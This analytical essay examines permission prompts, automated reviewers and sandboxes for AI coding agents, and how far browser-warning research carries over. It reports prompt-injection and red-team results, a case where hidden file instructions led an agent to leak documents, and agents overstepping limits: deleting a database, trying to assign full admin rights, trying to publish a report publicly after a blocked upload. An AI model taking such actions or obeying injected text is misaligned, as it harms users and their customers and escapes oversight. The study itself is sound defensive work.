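The reported 25% rise in pull requests also depends on who chose auto mode. For example, before auto mode existed, the Nuro engineer had begun building his own version, in which a small model approved routine actions. He now runs three or four sessions at once. Someone like that would probably submit more pull requests than a typical colleague, whichever mode he used.

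Anthropic doesn't say whether it compared auto mode users with other people or with their own earlier output. The second comparison would control for fixed differences between people, but not for model improvements over the same months. Pull requests are also an incomplete measure of productivity, because they vary in size and someone still has to review them.

Anthropic also reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions than under the old default. A large increase is plausible because the main cause of interruptions is gone, but some of it may come from auto mode encouraging Claude to continue without asking clarifying questions. Users may not welcome that change, since most of the developers surveyed by Wu and colleagues wanted such questions when their instructions were ambiguous.

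### Attacks by outside testers

For two weeks, the AI safety company Apollo Research inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions and checked whether auto mode caught them. It gave Anthropic some of the successful attacks, and Anthropic strengthened the classifier, mainly by giving it more information about its surroundings, such as whether a code repository was public. Apollo then tested the new version on attacks Anthropic had not seen.

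Across both sets, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. On the unseen attacks, auto mode caught about half of those it had previously missed, but missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. If it had originally missed 12% of the unseen attacks, these changes would leave it missing about 8%. Most of the improvement therefore seems to extend beyond the examples Apollo shared.

The 7% figure is weak evidence about ordinary use, as Anthropic acknowledges, because Apollo designed the attacks to find weaknesses. Anthropic also doesn't report whether the stronger version blocked more harmless actions, and the March tests showed that a reviewer can easily reduce its misses by blocking more.

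Anthropic commissioned a second company, Trajectory Labs, to test prompt injection. Trajectory Labs ran 72 scenarios ten times each, and none of the 720 attacks succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. But the latest Claude models were almost as resistant in bypass mode, where 0.09% of attacks succeeded on average, so the test could show almost no benefit from auto mode.

The same test is more informative about Codex. Attacks succeeded 19.0% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, in Full Access mode and 5.8% with Auto-review. Codex's reviewer and sandbox together seem to have stopped about two-thirds of the attacks that would otherwise have worked. Trajectory Labs tested both products through its own browser connection, which left out protections in the companies' browser tools. OpenAI had also updated Auto-review by the time Anthropic published the results.

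### OpenAI's review at the sandbox boundary

Auto-review applies only to requests to go beyond Codex's sandbox. In OpenAI's illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions, Codex made 720 such requests, and the reviewer approved 713. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the seven denials and stopped to ask the user after the other three.

The sandbox allowed 9,280 of the 10,000 actions without a prompt. Manual approval would have stopped the work for the other 720, but it stopped only three times, a reduction by a factor of 240. Trębacz and colleagues put the general figure at about 200. None of that reduction comes from the sandbox, because it also operates under manual approval.

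The reviewer's 99.1% approval rate comes from requests that OpenAI staff had already approved, so it measures only friction. Each denial may have been a false alarm or a correction of a careless approval. To measure risk, the researchers used mostly artificial test cases, because dangerous actions were too rare in OpenAI's own traffic.

| Test | Missed |
|---|---|
| Overreach, such as unintended data transfers and irreversible operations | 9.7% |
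| Prompt injection, three types of attack | 0.7% |
| The hard version of MonitoringBench, a set of recorded agent runs | 3.9% |

OpenAI's counting methods make two of these figures look better than they otherwise might. The miss rate for prompt injection would rise to 9.8% if it included destructive deletions and data tampering, although the researchers say the reviewer mostly allowed those actions because they were not serious enough to block. In MonitoringBench, OpenAI counted a run as a success if the reviewer would have rejected any action in it, so the reviewer had several chances to succeed.

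The 9.7% for overreach is also not directly comparable with auto mode's 17%, because OpenAI constructed its cases while Anthropic collected real ones, and the two reviewers handle different requests. A Codex agent can damage files inside the project folder without any review. Auto mode also allows edits to project files without review, but its classifier checks shell commands that could delete them.

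Unlike Anthropic's classifier, OpenAI's reviewer can read the agent's visible explanations and the results of its earlier actions. It can also look things up itself, though it rarely does. This access gives it context that auto mode lacks but exposes it to any misleading text the agent has read. *Shall We Approve?*, an October 2026 paper on coding agents, describes an approver that also receives a report of a command's effects. The approver's instructions include a warning that a report showing no harmful effect does not prove the command safe.

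OpenAI's own testers misled Auto-review in some cases. Trębacz and colleagues do not expect this kind of system ever to offer firm guarantees, and they add that it does not defend against a model that deliberately hides its intentions.

If the reviewer denies three requests in a row, or ten of the last 50, Codex ends the current turn. A user who disagrees with a denial can approve that exact action for one more attempt. The reviewer then takes the user's approval into account but can still refuse.

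### How a sandbox removes the need to ask

A reviewer has to judge each action, while a sandbox limits what any action can do. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) describes the sandbox the company added to Claude Code that October. The operating system prevents shell commands from changing files outside the project folder, and a separate program lets them connect only to approved sites. These limits also apply to any program a command starts.

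A sandbox needs to limit both network connections and file access. Without the network limit, a hijacked agent could read a password and send it to an attacker, and it could alter the system to gain network access if only its connections were limited. When both limits are in place, Claude Code can run a command without asking, because a mistake will rarely affect anything outside the project.

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that the sandbox reduced permission prompts by 84%. The figure measures prompts, not accidents, and the reduction would be smaller for work that constantly uses outside services.

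A sandbox restricts an agent even when nothing about a request looks suspicious. In February 2026, an Anthropic researcher testing the company's defenses tricked an employee into giving Claude Code instructions that looked routine but included sending out login credentials. Claude sent the credentials in 24 of 25 attempts. A reviewer that compares actions with the user's instructions has little basis for blocking this, since the user supplied the instructions. Anthropic concluded that only limits on files and connections would have prevented the leak.

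Anthropic chose a stronger boundary for people who can't evaluate shell commands. Claude Cowork, its agent for general office work, runs code in a virtual machine, a simulated computer that can reach only the folders the user has shared. Users can share a folder as read-only, fully editable, or editable without permission to delete. The last option would prevent many of the accidental deletions in public incident reports without requiring anyone to read a prompt.

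### Work that has to leave the sandbox

Much useful work requires access to something outside the sandbox. An agent may need to download a package from a new site, upload code to the team's shared repository or update a live service. Some tools cannot run in Claude Code's sandbox, including Docker, which developers use to package and run software. Anthropic's *Sandboxing* explains that Claude may then ask to run the command outside the sandbox, which prompts the user or, in auto mode, sends the request to the classifier. An administrator can forbid this, but then Claude cannot complete work that depends on those commands.

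Approving a destination can also permit more than the user intended. Claude Cowork has to contact Anthropic's servers to function, so its sandbox allowed that connection. An outside researcher showed that hidden instructions in a file could make the agent send the user's documents to someone else's account over the same connection. Anthropic closed this route and now treats approving a site as giving the agent access to everything that site can do.

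A network boundary might have interrupted the agent that deleted PocketOS's database, because the agent had to contact the hosting provider. But a developer who uses that provider every day would probably have approved the connection long before. The sandbox could not have told a deletion from a routine update, so the deletion would still have gone through unless someone had also restricted the agent's login credentials.

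A sandbox also doesn't protect the work inside it. Fewer than half of the incidents and attacks in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* involved harm outside the project folder. Confining the agent to that folder would have done little to prevent the others, and backups and version history protect better against them.

Both companies therefore combine boundaries with review. In Claude Code's auto mode, the agent can list the sites a sandboxed command needs, and the classifier reviews the list with the command. If the classifier approves, only that command gets access to those sites. For its own staff, OpenAI allows connections to expected sites, blocks some others and requires approval for unfamiliar ones. When too many harmless requests reach the reviewer, OpenAI advises users to adjust the boundary first, for example by adding a scratch folder the agent uses often. The agent can then damage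 anything in that folder without review, so the advice works best for folders whose contents are easy to replace.

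## Which browser findings carry over to agents

Even with automated review and sandboxes, users still have to answer some prompts, and the designers of those prompts could draw on more than a decade of research on browser warnings. Agent researchers already cite that research, sometimes incorrectly, but have tested only a few of its findings on agents.

### A misquoted click-through rate

Wang, Li and Tian argue in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (2026) that people have to stay involved in deciding what an agent may do, but that today's approval prompts wear them out. They compare this to browser security, where they say users click through more than 90% of SSL warnings without reading them.

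The source they cite for that figure, *99% False Positives* (2022), is about security operations centers, where analysts watch an organization's network for attacks. Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic surveyed 20 people who work in these centers and interviewed 21. The percentage in the title refers to false alarms, and the study did not measure how browser users respond to SSL warnings.

Telemetry shows click-through rates below 90%. In 2013, Akhawe and Felt measured rates of 33.0% in Firefox and 70.2% in Chrome. Chrome's rate fell to 38% after the 2014 redesign and to about 28% once the browser remembered decisions for a week. Sunshine and colleagues did find rates of 90% or more for the warnings in Firefox 2 and Internet Explorer 7, but the laboratory setting probably raised them. Akhawe and Felt also use the 90% figure in a hypothetical example, where a Chrome user turns back from one faulty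 site once and clicks through to a second one nine times.

Telemetry also cannot show whether anyone read the warning. The closest evidence is a small 2006 laboratory study that Akhawe and Felt describe, in which 15 of 22 participants (68%) quickly clicked through without reading.

In their 2015 Chrome study, Felt and colleagues found a large rise in adherence with redesigned SSL warnings, but they could not measure security because they didn't know which warnings came from real attacks. Wang and colleagues nevertheless cite the study when they write that the redesigned warnings "dramatically improved both compliance and security".

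Neither error affects the paper's observation that a single coding task can produce dozens of prompts. But the telemetry shows that people's response to a warning depends heavily on its design and on how often the same warning returns, whereas the 90% figure suggests that they ignore warnings whatever the design.

### Why a request differs from a warning

A browser blocks a page with no way to proceed when an attack is certain, and shows a warning that the user can override when the detection might be wrong. In both cases, turning back is the safer choice. A coding agent usually asks for permission because a command is of a type that could do harm, without any evidence that this one will.

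The analysts whom Alahmadi and colleagues interviewed distinguished false alarms, in which no security event had occurred, from "benign triggers", in which the alarm was correct but the behavior had a legitimate explanation. Most permission prompts resemble benign triggers. The agent really is about to change a file, for example, so detecting file changes more accurately would not remove the prompt. To remove it, the program would have to determine whether the user wanted the change.

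Adherence, the rate at which people heed a warning, is a poor goal for permission prompts when most requests are harmless. Suppose 10 of 1,000 requests are dangerous, and a redesign raises the refusal rate for dangerous and harmless requests alike by 27 percentage points, the size of the increase from Chrome's redesign. It would block about 3 more dangerous actions and 267 more harmless ones. A useful design should make people refuse more dangerous requests without refusing many more harmless ones, so a test has to measure both refusal rates.

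Browser findings also carry over less well because agents can prompt users far more often than browsers warn them. Most Chrome users saw at most one SSL warning a month, so they would need more than four years to see 50. Some testers in Anthropic's experiment saw more than 50 prompts in one session. A design that still worked in Chrome after four months could therefore lose its effect in an agent product within a day.

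Refusing is also more disruptive with an agent than in a browser. Someone who turns back from a website loses one page and can usually find another, but denying an agent's command may stall the whole task and force the user to explain what the agent should do instead. Agent users can also escape the prompts more completely. According to Felt and colleagues, some participants in the study by Sunshine and colleagues asked to switch browsers because Firefox's warning was too complicated to get past. A developer who is similarly frustrated with an agent's prompts can turn on bypass mode, which also removes every later prompt.

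### How well each finding transfers

| Browser finding | Agent counterpart | Agent studies | Likely transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design that favors the safe choice | A highlighted or recommended answer | None so far | Poor for routine requests, better when something specific looks wrong |
| Plain wording | The effect of a command in ordinary language | One small experiment on added facts | Good |
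| Extra steps | Retyping the name of whatever the agent will delete | None so far | Good only for rare, serious actions |
| Fewer false alarms | Screening out harmless requests | One experiment, no gain in care | Good for reducing interruptions, unproven for attention |
| Remembered decisions | Permissions limited by scope and time | One small study of scope | Good if the permission is narrow |
| Varied appearance | Prompts that change their look | None so far | Uncertain |
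| Better timing | Approving a plan, or reviewing changes at the end | Indirect evidence | Good for actions the user can undo |

Wording may matter more for agents than it did for browsers. Chrome's new text barely changed adherence, perhaps because it described a general danger that might not be present. An agent's prompt can state what is about to happen to a particular file or payment. Hossain and colleagues raised the catch rate considerably by adding such facts, although they tested more information rather than simpler language. Yan used the same plain descriptions in all three groups, so the study cannot show whether plain language helped. As for which facts to include, *Let the Agent Do It?* concluded that users care whether an action matches what they wanted, whether they can undo it, and whether they can work out afterward what happened.

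The design that worked best in Chrome, which used a bright button for the safe choice, is the hardest to transfer to agents. Highlighting "deny" on every prompt would mostly obstruct legitimate work, and highlighting "allow" could lead people to approve the few dangerous requests even faster. Yan deliberately avoided recommending approval. A recommendation makes more sense when the program has a specific reason for it, such as a command that affects files the user never mentioned.

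Extra steps have a similar limit. Felt and colleagues put the benefit of such steps in browsers at 2% to 15%, depending on how complicated each step was. Someone who answers 50 prompts a day, nearly all of them harmless, would spend about three more minutes a day if each prompt required swiping across the important text, as in the experiments by Bravo-Lillo and colleagues. Typing a database's name before deleting it takes a few seconds and is rarely needed, and the name might reveal a mistake.

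Removing false alarms reduces interruptions, but it may not make people more attentive to the remaining prompts. In Yan's study, overreach made up 39% of prompts when people reviewed every action and 70% when a model screened the requests first. People in the screened group still blocked slightly less of the overreach. But the sessions were short, so participants had little time to notice that a prompt had become a stronger sign of trouble.

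Screening also makes mistakes. In a separate test, Yan used a model to sort 120 software tools by what they could do, then simulated rules that prohibited each kind of action. The model failed to block 14% of the tools it should have blocked and wrongly blocked 4% of the others. Referring uncertain cases to the user cut the rate of missed tools to 11% but raised the rate of wrongly blocked tools to 7%.

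People can find a warning useful and still not respond to it. *Safety Nudges* (2026) tested warnings that appeared while people used AI and covered problems such as overconfident answers. Users rated 80% of the warnings about relying on AI for health or legal matters as helpful, compared with 42% of those about treating the AI as human. In most interactions, users continued without explicitly responding to the warning. Some may have responded in ways the logs did not record, since participants reported checking consequential or questionable claims more often.

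Chrome remembered a user's decision for only one site and one week. An agent's "always allow" often covers every later use of a tool, whatever the tool does. Li and colleagues replayed 50 real sessions from six developers and found that 291 of the 1,435 tool calls went beyond what the user had authorized. In one of these calls, an agent that had been working in `projectA` deleted a folder under `projectB`. Ordinary "always allow" permissions would have stopped none of the 291 calls, Claude Code's auto mode stopped 6, and the researchers' own system, ConLeash, flagged 278.

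That comparison favors ConLeash, because the researchers labeled the calls using its definition of a boundary, and going beyond earlier permission isn't always harmful. They note that auto mode is instead designed to detect actions that are risky in themselves. ConLeash cannot yet handle limits such as "allow for today", so the other half of Chrome's policy, the expiry date, is untested on agents. A lab could test it with Google's method, by letting permissions expire at different times and counting how often users then refuse something they had previously allowed.

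Products may be slow to adopt such designs. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) compared 21 proposed permission systems with five commercial agents and found large gaps in usability, transparency and user control, particularly between academic and commercial systems.

Varying a prompt's appearance helped students notice prohibited app permissions over three weeks, but they saw only about five screens a day. A developer who answers 50 prompts a day would get used to the same set of designs much sooner. Constant changes could also make it harder to find the file name or amount that matters.

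Better timing seems more promising because software can hold back many of an agent's changes. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* describes YoloFS, a file system that keeps an agent's changes separate from the user's real files until the user accepts them. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as before (99%) and needed the user less. On 11 tasks with hidden damage, agents noticed and reversed it in 8, and the changes in the other 3 were still waiting for the user's decision. These tests show that a product can move the decision to the end of the work, but not that people would then spot the damage in a long list of changes.

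Some decisions cannot wait, because nobody can undo the disclosure of a password. YoloFS therefore prompts the user before an agent reads sensitive files. For reversible actions, Yan suggests a short countdown during which the user can cancel, but this idea also needs testing.

### Rewriting an opaque shell prompt

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* reproduces a real prompt from Codex. The user had asked it to replace "hello" with "replaced" in a file called `foo`, one level above the project folder. Codex asked permission to run a short script that checked whether the file existed, changed it and searched it for both words. The only part that changed anything was this:

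`sed -i 's/hello/replaced/g' ../foo`

One of the answers was "Yes, and don't ask again for sed -i". That sounds like permission to repeat a small edit, but `sed -i` can change any text file the user can change. A rewritten prompt might look like this:

```
Change one line in a file outside your project?

File:     /home/user/foo
Change:   "hello" becomes "replaced"
Undo:     No backup of the old version
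Request:  Matches what you asked for

[ Allow once (recommended) ]    [ Don't allow ]

Allow edits to this file until the task ends
Show command
```

Each change draws on a browser finding or on the advice behind Chrome's redesign, but the evidence from agents is uneven.

| Change to the prompt | Basis in browser research | Evidence from agents |
|---|---|---|
| States the effect | Plain wording | Partly tested, because Hossain and colleagues added facts as well as changing how they presented them |
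| Gives the full location and says it is outside the project | Specific description of what is at risk | Partly tested as one of several added details |
| Says whether the user can undo it | Specific description of the consequences | Untested on its own |
| Recommends an answer | Design that favors one choice | Untested |
| Limits the lasting permission to one file and one task | Remembered decisions | Narrow scope tested with 16 people, expiry untested |
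| Puts the command behind a link | Technical details under "Advanced" | Untested |

The last change may suit office workers better than developers. Few Chrome users opened the extra explanations in 2013, so a developer who relies on the exact command should probably see it without clicking.

The description also has to be correct. One written by the model can be wrong because the model misinterprets its own command or because an attacker's hidden instructions make it describe the command falsely. It is safer for the surrounding program to run the command on a separate copy and report what changed. That works for a file edit but not for a command that sends an email or contacts a live service. When the program can't determine the effect, it should tell the user so in the prompt instead of showing a reassuring guess.

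The recommendation is the weakest part of this example. If the program can verify that the edit matches the request, it could make a backup and proceed. A recommendation would be more useful if the agent had tried to run the same replacement on `../*`, which covers every file in the parent folder. The prompt could then highlight "Don't allow" and explain, "You asked to change foo. This could change every file in the folder." The program would have grounds to recommend one answer in this case, much as a browser does.

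### A live experiment on prompt design

Small studies with simulated agents cannot settle whether these changes work for people who see prompts every day. A lab could find out by randomly assigning consenting users of a real agent to different prompt designs for several weeks. Each user should keep the same design throughout, because habits formed with one would affect responses to the next.

Four versions would answer the main questions:

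- The command alone, as now
- The effect in plain language
- The effect, scope and whether the user can undo it
- The same information with a recommended answer when the program has grounds for one

Comparing each version with the one before it would isolate the effect of each addition, as Google did when it tested Chrome's new text in the old design. The lab could also have a model screen out harmless requests for half the users in each group, to test whether people pay more attention when prompts are rarer.

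To measure the catch rate, the program would occasionally add a request that clearly exceeded the user's task, such as deleting an unrelated folder. It would discard this request whatever the user answered. Anthropic used a similar method with its paid testers, changing only the text they saw. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends such "habituation testing" for firms that say a human approves their agents' actions. It argues that if approval is a formality, the agent is more autonomous than the firm's policy states.

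A live test should add planted requests alongside the real ones, not replace them, so that nobody approves a real command without seeing it. Some planted requests should be harmless but unusual, to show whether a design just makes people refuse anything unfamiliar. Users would agree in advance to occasional tests without knowing when to expect them. Knowing about the tests might make everyone somewhat more careful, but it should affect all groups about equally.

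The planted requests would have to be rare, because frequent ones would teach people to expect danger. One per person may be enough in a large product. If users caught 13.6% of them with the current design, as in Anthropic's experiment, a lab would need about 850 users per design to have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement to 18.6%. Hossain and colleagues had 20 people per design, which is enough to suggest large effects but not to measure modest ones.

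The results should include everyone assigned to a design, even people who later turn off their prompts. Suppose one design catches 30% of dangerous requests among people who keep the prompts on, but leads 40% of its users to switch to bypass mode. Another catches 20% and leads only 5% to switch. Across all users, the first catches 18% and the second 19%, so the first is slightly worse overall. The lab would also need to record refusals of legitimate requests, broad allow rules, time spent on prompts and whether people finished their tasks.

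Real dangerous requests would still arrive during the experiment, so every group should keep the same sandbox and blocks on the most destructive actions. Google's researchers watched their Chrome experiment closely and planned to stop it if any new warning reduced adherence. An agent lab could similarly plan to stop if catch rates fell or more users switched to bypass mode.

Recruitment would still limit the conclusions. Now that automated review is the default in Claude Code, people who keep approving actions by hand may be unusually careful or work on unusually sensitive projects. The lab could partly correct for this by inviting a random sample of all users to return to manual approval for the study, though the most impatient would probably decline. The lab would also need a separate trial with an agent that shops or sends email before applying the results to people who never see a shell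 command.

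## What a lab should do when users ask for a prompt to be removed

When users ask a lab to remove a safety prompt, the lab can keep, change, replace or delete it. Researchers and companies disagree about which is best, largely because they disagree about who can best judge an agent's actions.

### Who should judge the action

Wang and colleagues argue that people have to stay involved because only users know what they want. An instruction such as "fix this bug" leaves many decisions open, and a better model cannot supply information that nobody wrote down. An attacker who can mislead the agent may also be able to mislead a model that reviews it. When prompts tire users, they propose improving human participation rather than reducing it.

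They also cite their April 2026 finding that 15 of 21 agent products asked for approval as the agent worked, and that none used a model to check actions against the user's request. That evidence is now out of date, because Claude Code's auto mode makes roughly this check and became the default in August.

A more serious problem is that people can know what they want and still not notice when a command does something else. Presumably few of Anthropic's paid testers wanted to run a clearly dangerous command, yet 86% approved one. What users know about their goals may be more useful when the agent asks what they meant. Wang and colleagues cite a study in which letting agents ask for clarification improved task success by up to 74%. That supports asking users about the task, but not necessarily asking them to approve each command.

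Anthropic and OpenAI defend automated review by comparing it with what users do. Anthropic tested whether auto mode was at least as safe as "an average user clicking through prompts" and concluded that it was. Trębacz and colleagues add that an agent trained to finish tasks may treat an approval requirement as an obstacle, so a separate model with a narrower job should make the approval decision.

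Anthropic gives examples from its own staff's work. In one, Claude tried to stop processes across about 2,000 pods, which are groups of running programs, and had queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of GPUs. In another, a user asked for read-only access to billing, and Claude tried to assign a role with full administrative control. Auto mode stopped both actions. A hurried user might have approved the second because it resembled the change they had asked for.

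However, manual approval works best for some people and tasks, which an average doesn't show. For example, an engineer who reads every command on a production system may do better than the classifier. The classifier also has the same weaknesses for every user, so an attack that gets past it once may work against all of them.

Supporters of sandboxes and fixed rules prefer not to depend on anyone's judgment when an agent acts. An agent that cannot reach the production database cannot delete it, even if a tired user would approve the deletion. Michael and Roesner favor enforcement by ordinary code because it is more predictable than a model and harder to attack. But someone has to write the rules, and Wang and colleagues report that AgentSpec, a research system that can use a model to write them, missed nearly 30% of the necessary ones. Rules also don't establish whether the user wants a permitted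 action.

Others would leave the choice to an informed user. Michael and Roesner give the example of a rule that lets an agent send passport details only to recognized airlines. The rule is too strict for someone who books through a specialist travel service and too loose for someone who never wants to share those details, so no single default suits both.

Users often can't foresee what their choice will cover. In Yan's simulated day, every attempt to read private data was overreach, so a "never" rule would have blocked all of it without stopping any necessary work. Only 10 of 35 people chose "never", while 23 chose "ask". Settings can also mislead people who choose carefully. When Michael and Roesner set a permission in the Claude chatbot to "Needs approval", the chatbot still created an email draft without asking.

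### A simple model of a prompt's value

Two quantities help to compare these options:

Harm prevented = dangerous actions shown × catch rate × average harm of each

Cost of prompts = all prompts shown × cost of answering one

Suppose 1,000 prompts include two dangerous actions, each of which would do $5,000 of damage, and users catch 10% of dangerous actions. The prompts prevent $1,000 of damage on average. If each takes five seconds to answer and the user's time is worth $60 an hour, answering them all costs about $83. The prompts are therefore worthwhile, but they wouldn't be if each dangerous action did only $200 of damage. Lost concentration and refusals of harmless actions add to the cost. Even a worthwhile prompt may be a poor choice if a replacement would prevent more harm.

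People also tend to catch a smaller share of dangerous actions as prompts multiply, so adding prompts can reduce protection. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated this with 125 agent actions, many of them deliberately ambiguous. A model scored the risk of each action and sent the riskier ones to a simulated reviewer. The reviewer caught every dangerous action at first, but after a set number of reviews, its reliability fell by two percentage points with each further review, to a minimum of 20%.

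When the reviewer's performance began to decline after 25 reviews, asking about every action let 57% of the dangerous ones through, while asking about only the riskiest 64% of actions let 42% through. Beyond 64%, the harm from tiring the reviewer outweighed the benefit of showing them more actions. If the reviewer never tired, asking about almost every action would be the best policy under the costs Turan assumed.

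An attacker could exploit the same weakness by hiding one malicious action among many harmless ones. In the simulation, a system that asked the user about 88% of routine actions approved the malicious one 40% of the time after 50 harmless actions. A system that asked the user about 26% of routine actions kept the attacker's success rate at zero until there were about 100 harmless actions.

These results follow from the fatigue curve that Turan assumed, not from observations of people. The simulated reviewer also made no mistakes when fresh, unlike Anthropic's testers.

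### One dangerous prompt in a hundred

Suppose an agent shows 100 prompts in a session and one of them, chosen at random, is dangerous. Suppose also, based on Anthropic's figures, that the user catches 17% of dangerous actions in the first 50 prompts and 5% after that. The dangerous prompt is equally likely to fall in either half, so the user has roughly an 11% chance of catching it.

Now suppose a filter approves most actions and sends only a few to the user, whose catch rate stays at 17%. If the filter wrongly approves 35% of dangerous actions, the user sees the other 65% and catches 17% of those, which is again about 11% of the total. The filter can therefore miss up to about 35% of dangerous actions before protection falls below that level, and the user is spared almost all the prompts.

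The calculation makes several assumptions:

- The number of prompts causes the decline in attention, which happens all at once after the fiftieth.
- A user who sees only a few prompts pays as much attention as one at the start of a long session.
- Users would have been equally likely to catch the actions that the filter misses and the ones it flags.
- Refusing an action prevents the harm, so the agent doesn't cause it another way.

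The third assumption probably makes the limit too strict. In Anthropic's experiment, people rarely caught the commands that auto mode missed, so hiding those commands would reduce protection only slightly.

Changing the length of the session changes the answer considerably:

| Prompts in the session | Dangerous action caught if the user sees every prompt | Share the filter can miss |
|---|---|---|
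| 50 | 17% | 0% |
| 100 | 11% | 35% |
| 200 | 8% | 53% |
| 500 | 6% | 64% |

In a session of 50 prompts or fewer, the filter saves time, but any overreach it misses reduces protection. The 50-prompt limit depends on how much users' attention declines, regardless of its starting level. Yan's participants blocked 59.6% of overreach when they saw all 18 actions, and those who saw only 10 did no better. On those figures, a filter that missed any overreach would have made people less safe.

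A filter's effectiveness also depends on whether it blocks dangerous actions itself or refers them to the user. If users catch 17% of the dangerous actions referred to them, they would approve the other 83% even though the filter had flagged them correctly. A filter that blocked dangerous actions itself could miss up to 89% of them and still match the 11% that users catch alone. Auto mode usually blocks. It missed 17% of overreach in Anthropic's own tests, but Ji and colleagues measured a miss rate of about 81% on deliberately ambiguous tasks, which is close to the 89% limit. Automatic blocking also stops some harmless actions, so users need a way to overrule it when they have a specific reason.

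### Finding out what users want changed

Suppose users ask a lab to remove the prompt that appears before a coding agent uploads code. Some may want the agent to remember an earlier answer, some may want it to work overnight, and others may have found a setting that doesn't work. The lab should ask users what they were doing when the prompt annoyed them, and check which uploads triggered it. If nine in ten of those uploads went to the team's private repository, users may not object to a prompt before their code becomes public.

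A high approval rate doesn't show that a prompt can safely be removed, since users may also approve requests because they are tired or facing a deadline. Wang and colleagues cite a system that learned from users' earlier decisions and predicted their approvals with 85.1% accuracy, but such a system may also learn to repeat careless approvals.

### Measuring what the prompt catches

The lab then needs to estimate the prompt's catch rate. It can do this by planting known errors, or "canaries", as *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) recommends. With 200 planted requests and a catch rate of 11%, the margin of error would be about four percentage points either way, which is small enough to distinguish a prompt that hardly works from one that catches half of dangerous actions.

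The planted actions have to be clearly unauthorized. Turan had a model label the 125 actions while playing a cautious, a pragmatic and a strict reviewer, and its labels in the three roles agreed only moderately on which actions were risky. The lab could ask several people to judge the planted actions independently and keep only those they all reject.

Mitchell and colleagues also suggest indirect signs of declining attention, such as people spending less time on each review while approving just as often, or no longer asking for more information when the stakes rise. These signs are easier to collect but harder to interpret, because an experienced user may be faster and more accurate. They also amount to workplace surveillance, and an employer could use them to judge staff. Reporting catch rates for each prompt rather than each person would reduce that risk.

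A low catch rate is a reason to look for something better, but not to delete the prompt immediately. A prompt that catches 11% of dangerous uploads still prevents more leaks than no prompt at all. If the catch rate is high, any replacement has a high rate to match.

The lab should also not treat approvals as proof that the agent did well. Mitchell and colleagues warn that training an agent on approvals from tired users could teach it to write confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim. The prompts would then become less effective even if their design stayed the same.

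### Alternatives to deleting the prompt

For uploads, a lab could start by narrowing the prompt's scope, so that the agent stops asking about the team's private repository but still asks about public or unfamiliar ones. According to Anthropic, auto mode already checks whether a destination is public, private or trusted, because an upload that is routine in one place can be a leak in another.

Better wording could help with the prompts that remain. A prompt about uploading code should say who will be able to see the code and whether the user can withdraw it. *Let the Agent Do It?* also recommends letting users say whether they are refusing one action or a whole approach, because someone who refuses an upload may mean "not to this repository" or "don't publish this code anywhere". A refusal that covered only one destination would not have prevented one of Anthropic's internal incidents, in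 which an upload to a company drive failed and Claude tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site.

The lab could also replace many small approvals with one larger one. Mitchell and colleagues suggest letting the agent finish a unit of work and then showing the user all the changes together, which suits edits that the program can hold back until the user accepts them. Users could also approve a plan at the start, since Claude Code users reject plans far more often than commands. But Mitchell and colleagues also cite research in which developers treated a plan as a "faithful proxy" for what the agent would do, so the program should ask again before the agent does anything consequential that the plan did not include.

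A sandbox suits work that can stay inside it, such as running tests. In the survey for *Let the Agent Do It?*, 82% of respondents said they were more likely to grant permission in a controlled or isolated environment. Uploads have to leave the sandbox, so automated review suits them better, along with a fixed block on destinations the organization never uses.

Removing a prompt without replacing it makes sense when the action that triggers it can no longer do serious harm, as when Windows programs stopped needing administrator rights. It can also make sense when the user can easily undo the action and will notice if something goes wrong.

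### Releasing the change in stages

The lab can test the change on its own staff, then on volunteers, then on a small random share of users while the others keep the old prompt. At first, Anthropic kept auto mode optional for business customers so administrators had time to review it.

Serious harm may be too rare to measure in a small trial. If it occurs in 1 of 10,000 sessions, a lab would need about 235,000 sessions in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a doubling. A lab could reach that number quickly with a large product, but with a small one it would have to rely on planted requests and near misses. Outside testers should keep attacking the replacement after its release, because Microsoft's early tests of Windows 7 could not show how attackers would adapt.

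The lab should decide before the release what would make it restore the prompt. For the upload prompt, it could choose these conditions:

- Unrequested disclosures are more common among users with the new design than among those with the old one.
- Planted requests get past the replacement more often than they got past users.
- Outside testers find a reliable way around the replacement, and the lab cannot fix it within a week.
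- Any user's agent publishes a customer's private data because the prompt was missing.

Setting the conditions early makes it harder to explain away bad results once users are accustomed to fewer interruptions. The lab also needs to name someone with the authority to reverse the change, and to make sure it can restore the prompt without users having to install an update. It may need to restore the prompt for only one kind of upload.

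### Prompts that should survive any request

A lab should keep some prompts even if users dislike them. In the simple model, these are those that appear rarely and guard against severe harm. They cover irreversible actions, spending and the disclosure of private information.

Users can sometimes approve purchases in advance. If a user authorizes the agent to spend up to $50 at one shop this week, it need not ask about each purchase within that limit. A general instruction to stop asking about money is different because it does not specify the amount or the recipient.

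These prompts also have to stay rare. If an agent asks before deleting each temporary file, users will probably pay less attention when it asks about the only copy of a contract. The program should check whether a backup exists and show the prompt only for deletions the user cannot reverse.

A prompt is weak protection by itself. Among Yan's participants who approved or denied every action, 35% let the assistant permanently delete an old work timesheet, 32% let it buy an airport lounge pass, and 35% let it read private messages, though none of these actions was part of the task. A lab should therefore add a recovery period for deletions and a spending limit for purchases.

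Disclosure needs stricter limits because nobody can make a recipient forget a password or a medical record. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, 59% of respondents said they would never give an agent access to email or other personal information. For passwords and other secrets, blocking the transfer is safer than asking the user to approve it.

### Harm to people who never consented

A user can reasonably accept a risk to their own files but has a much weaker claim to accept one on behalf of colleagues, customers or strangers. Suppose a leaked customer list would cost the user $100 and the customers $10,000. A user who considers only their own loss counts about 1% of the harm, and so sees the prompt as a waste of time even if it is well worth keeping.

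Asking users more often is a poor remedy because they have little at stake. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that someone other than the person who benefits from an agent's work approve it, and that organizations consider a second reviewer for consequential actions. A company could require a second reviewer before an agent emails all its customers or changes their records.

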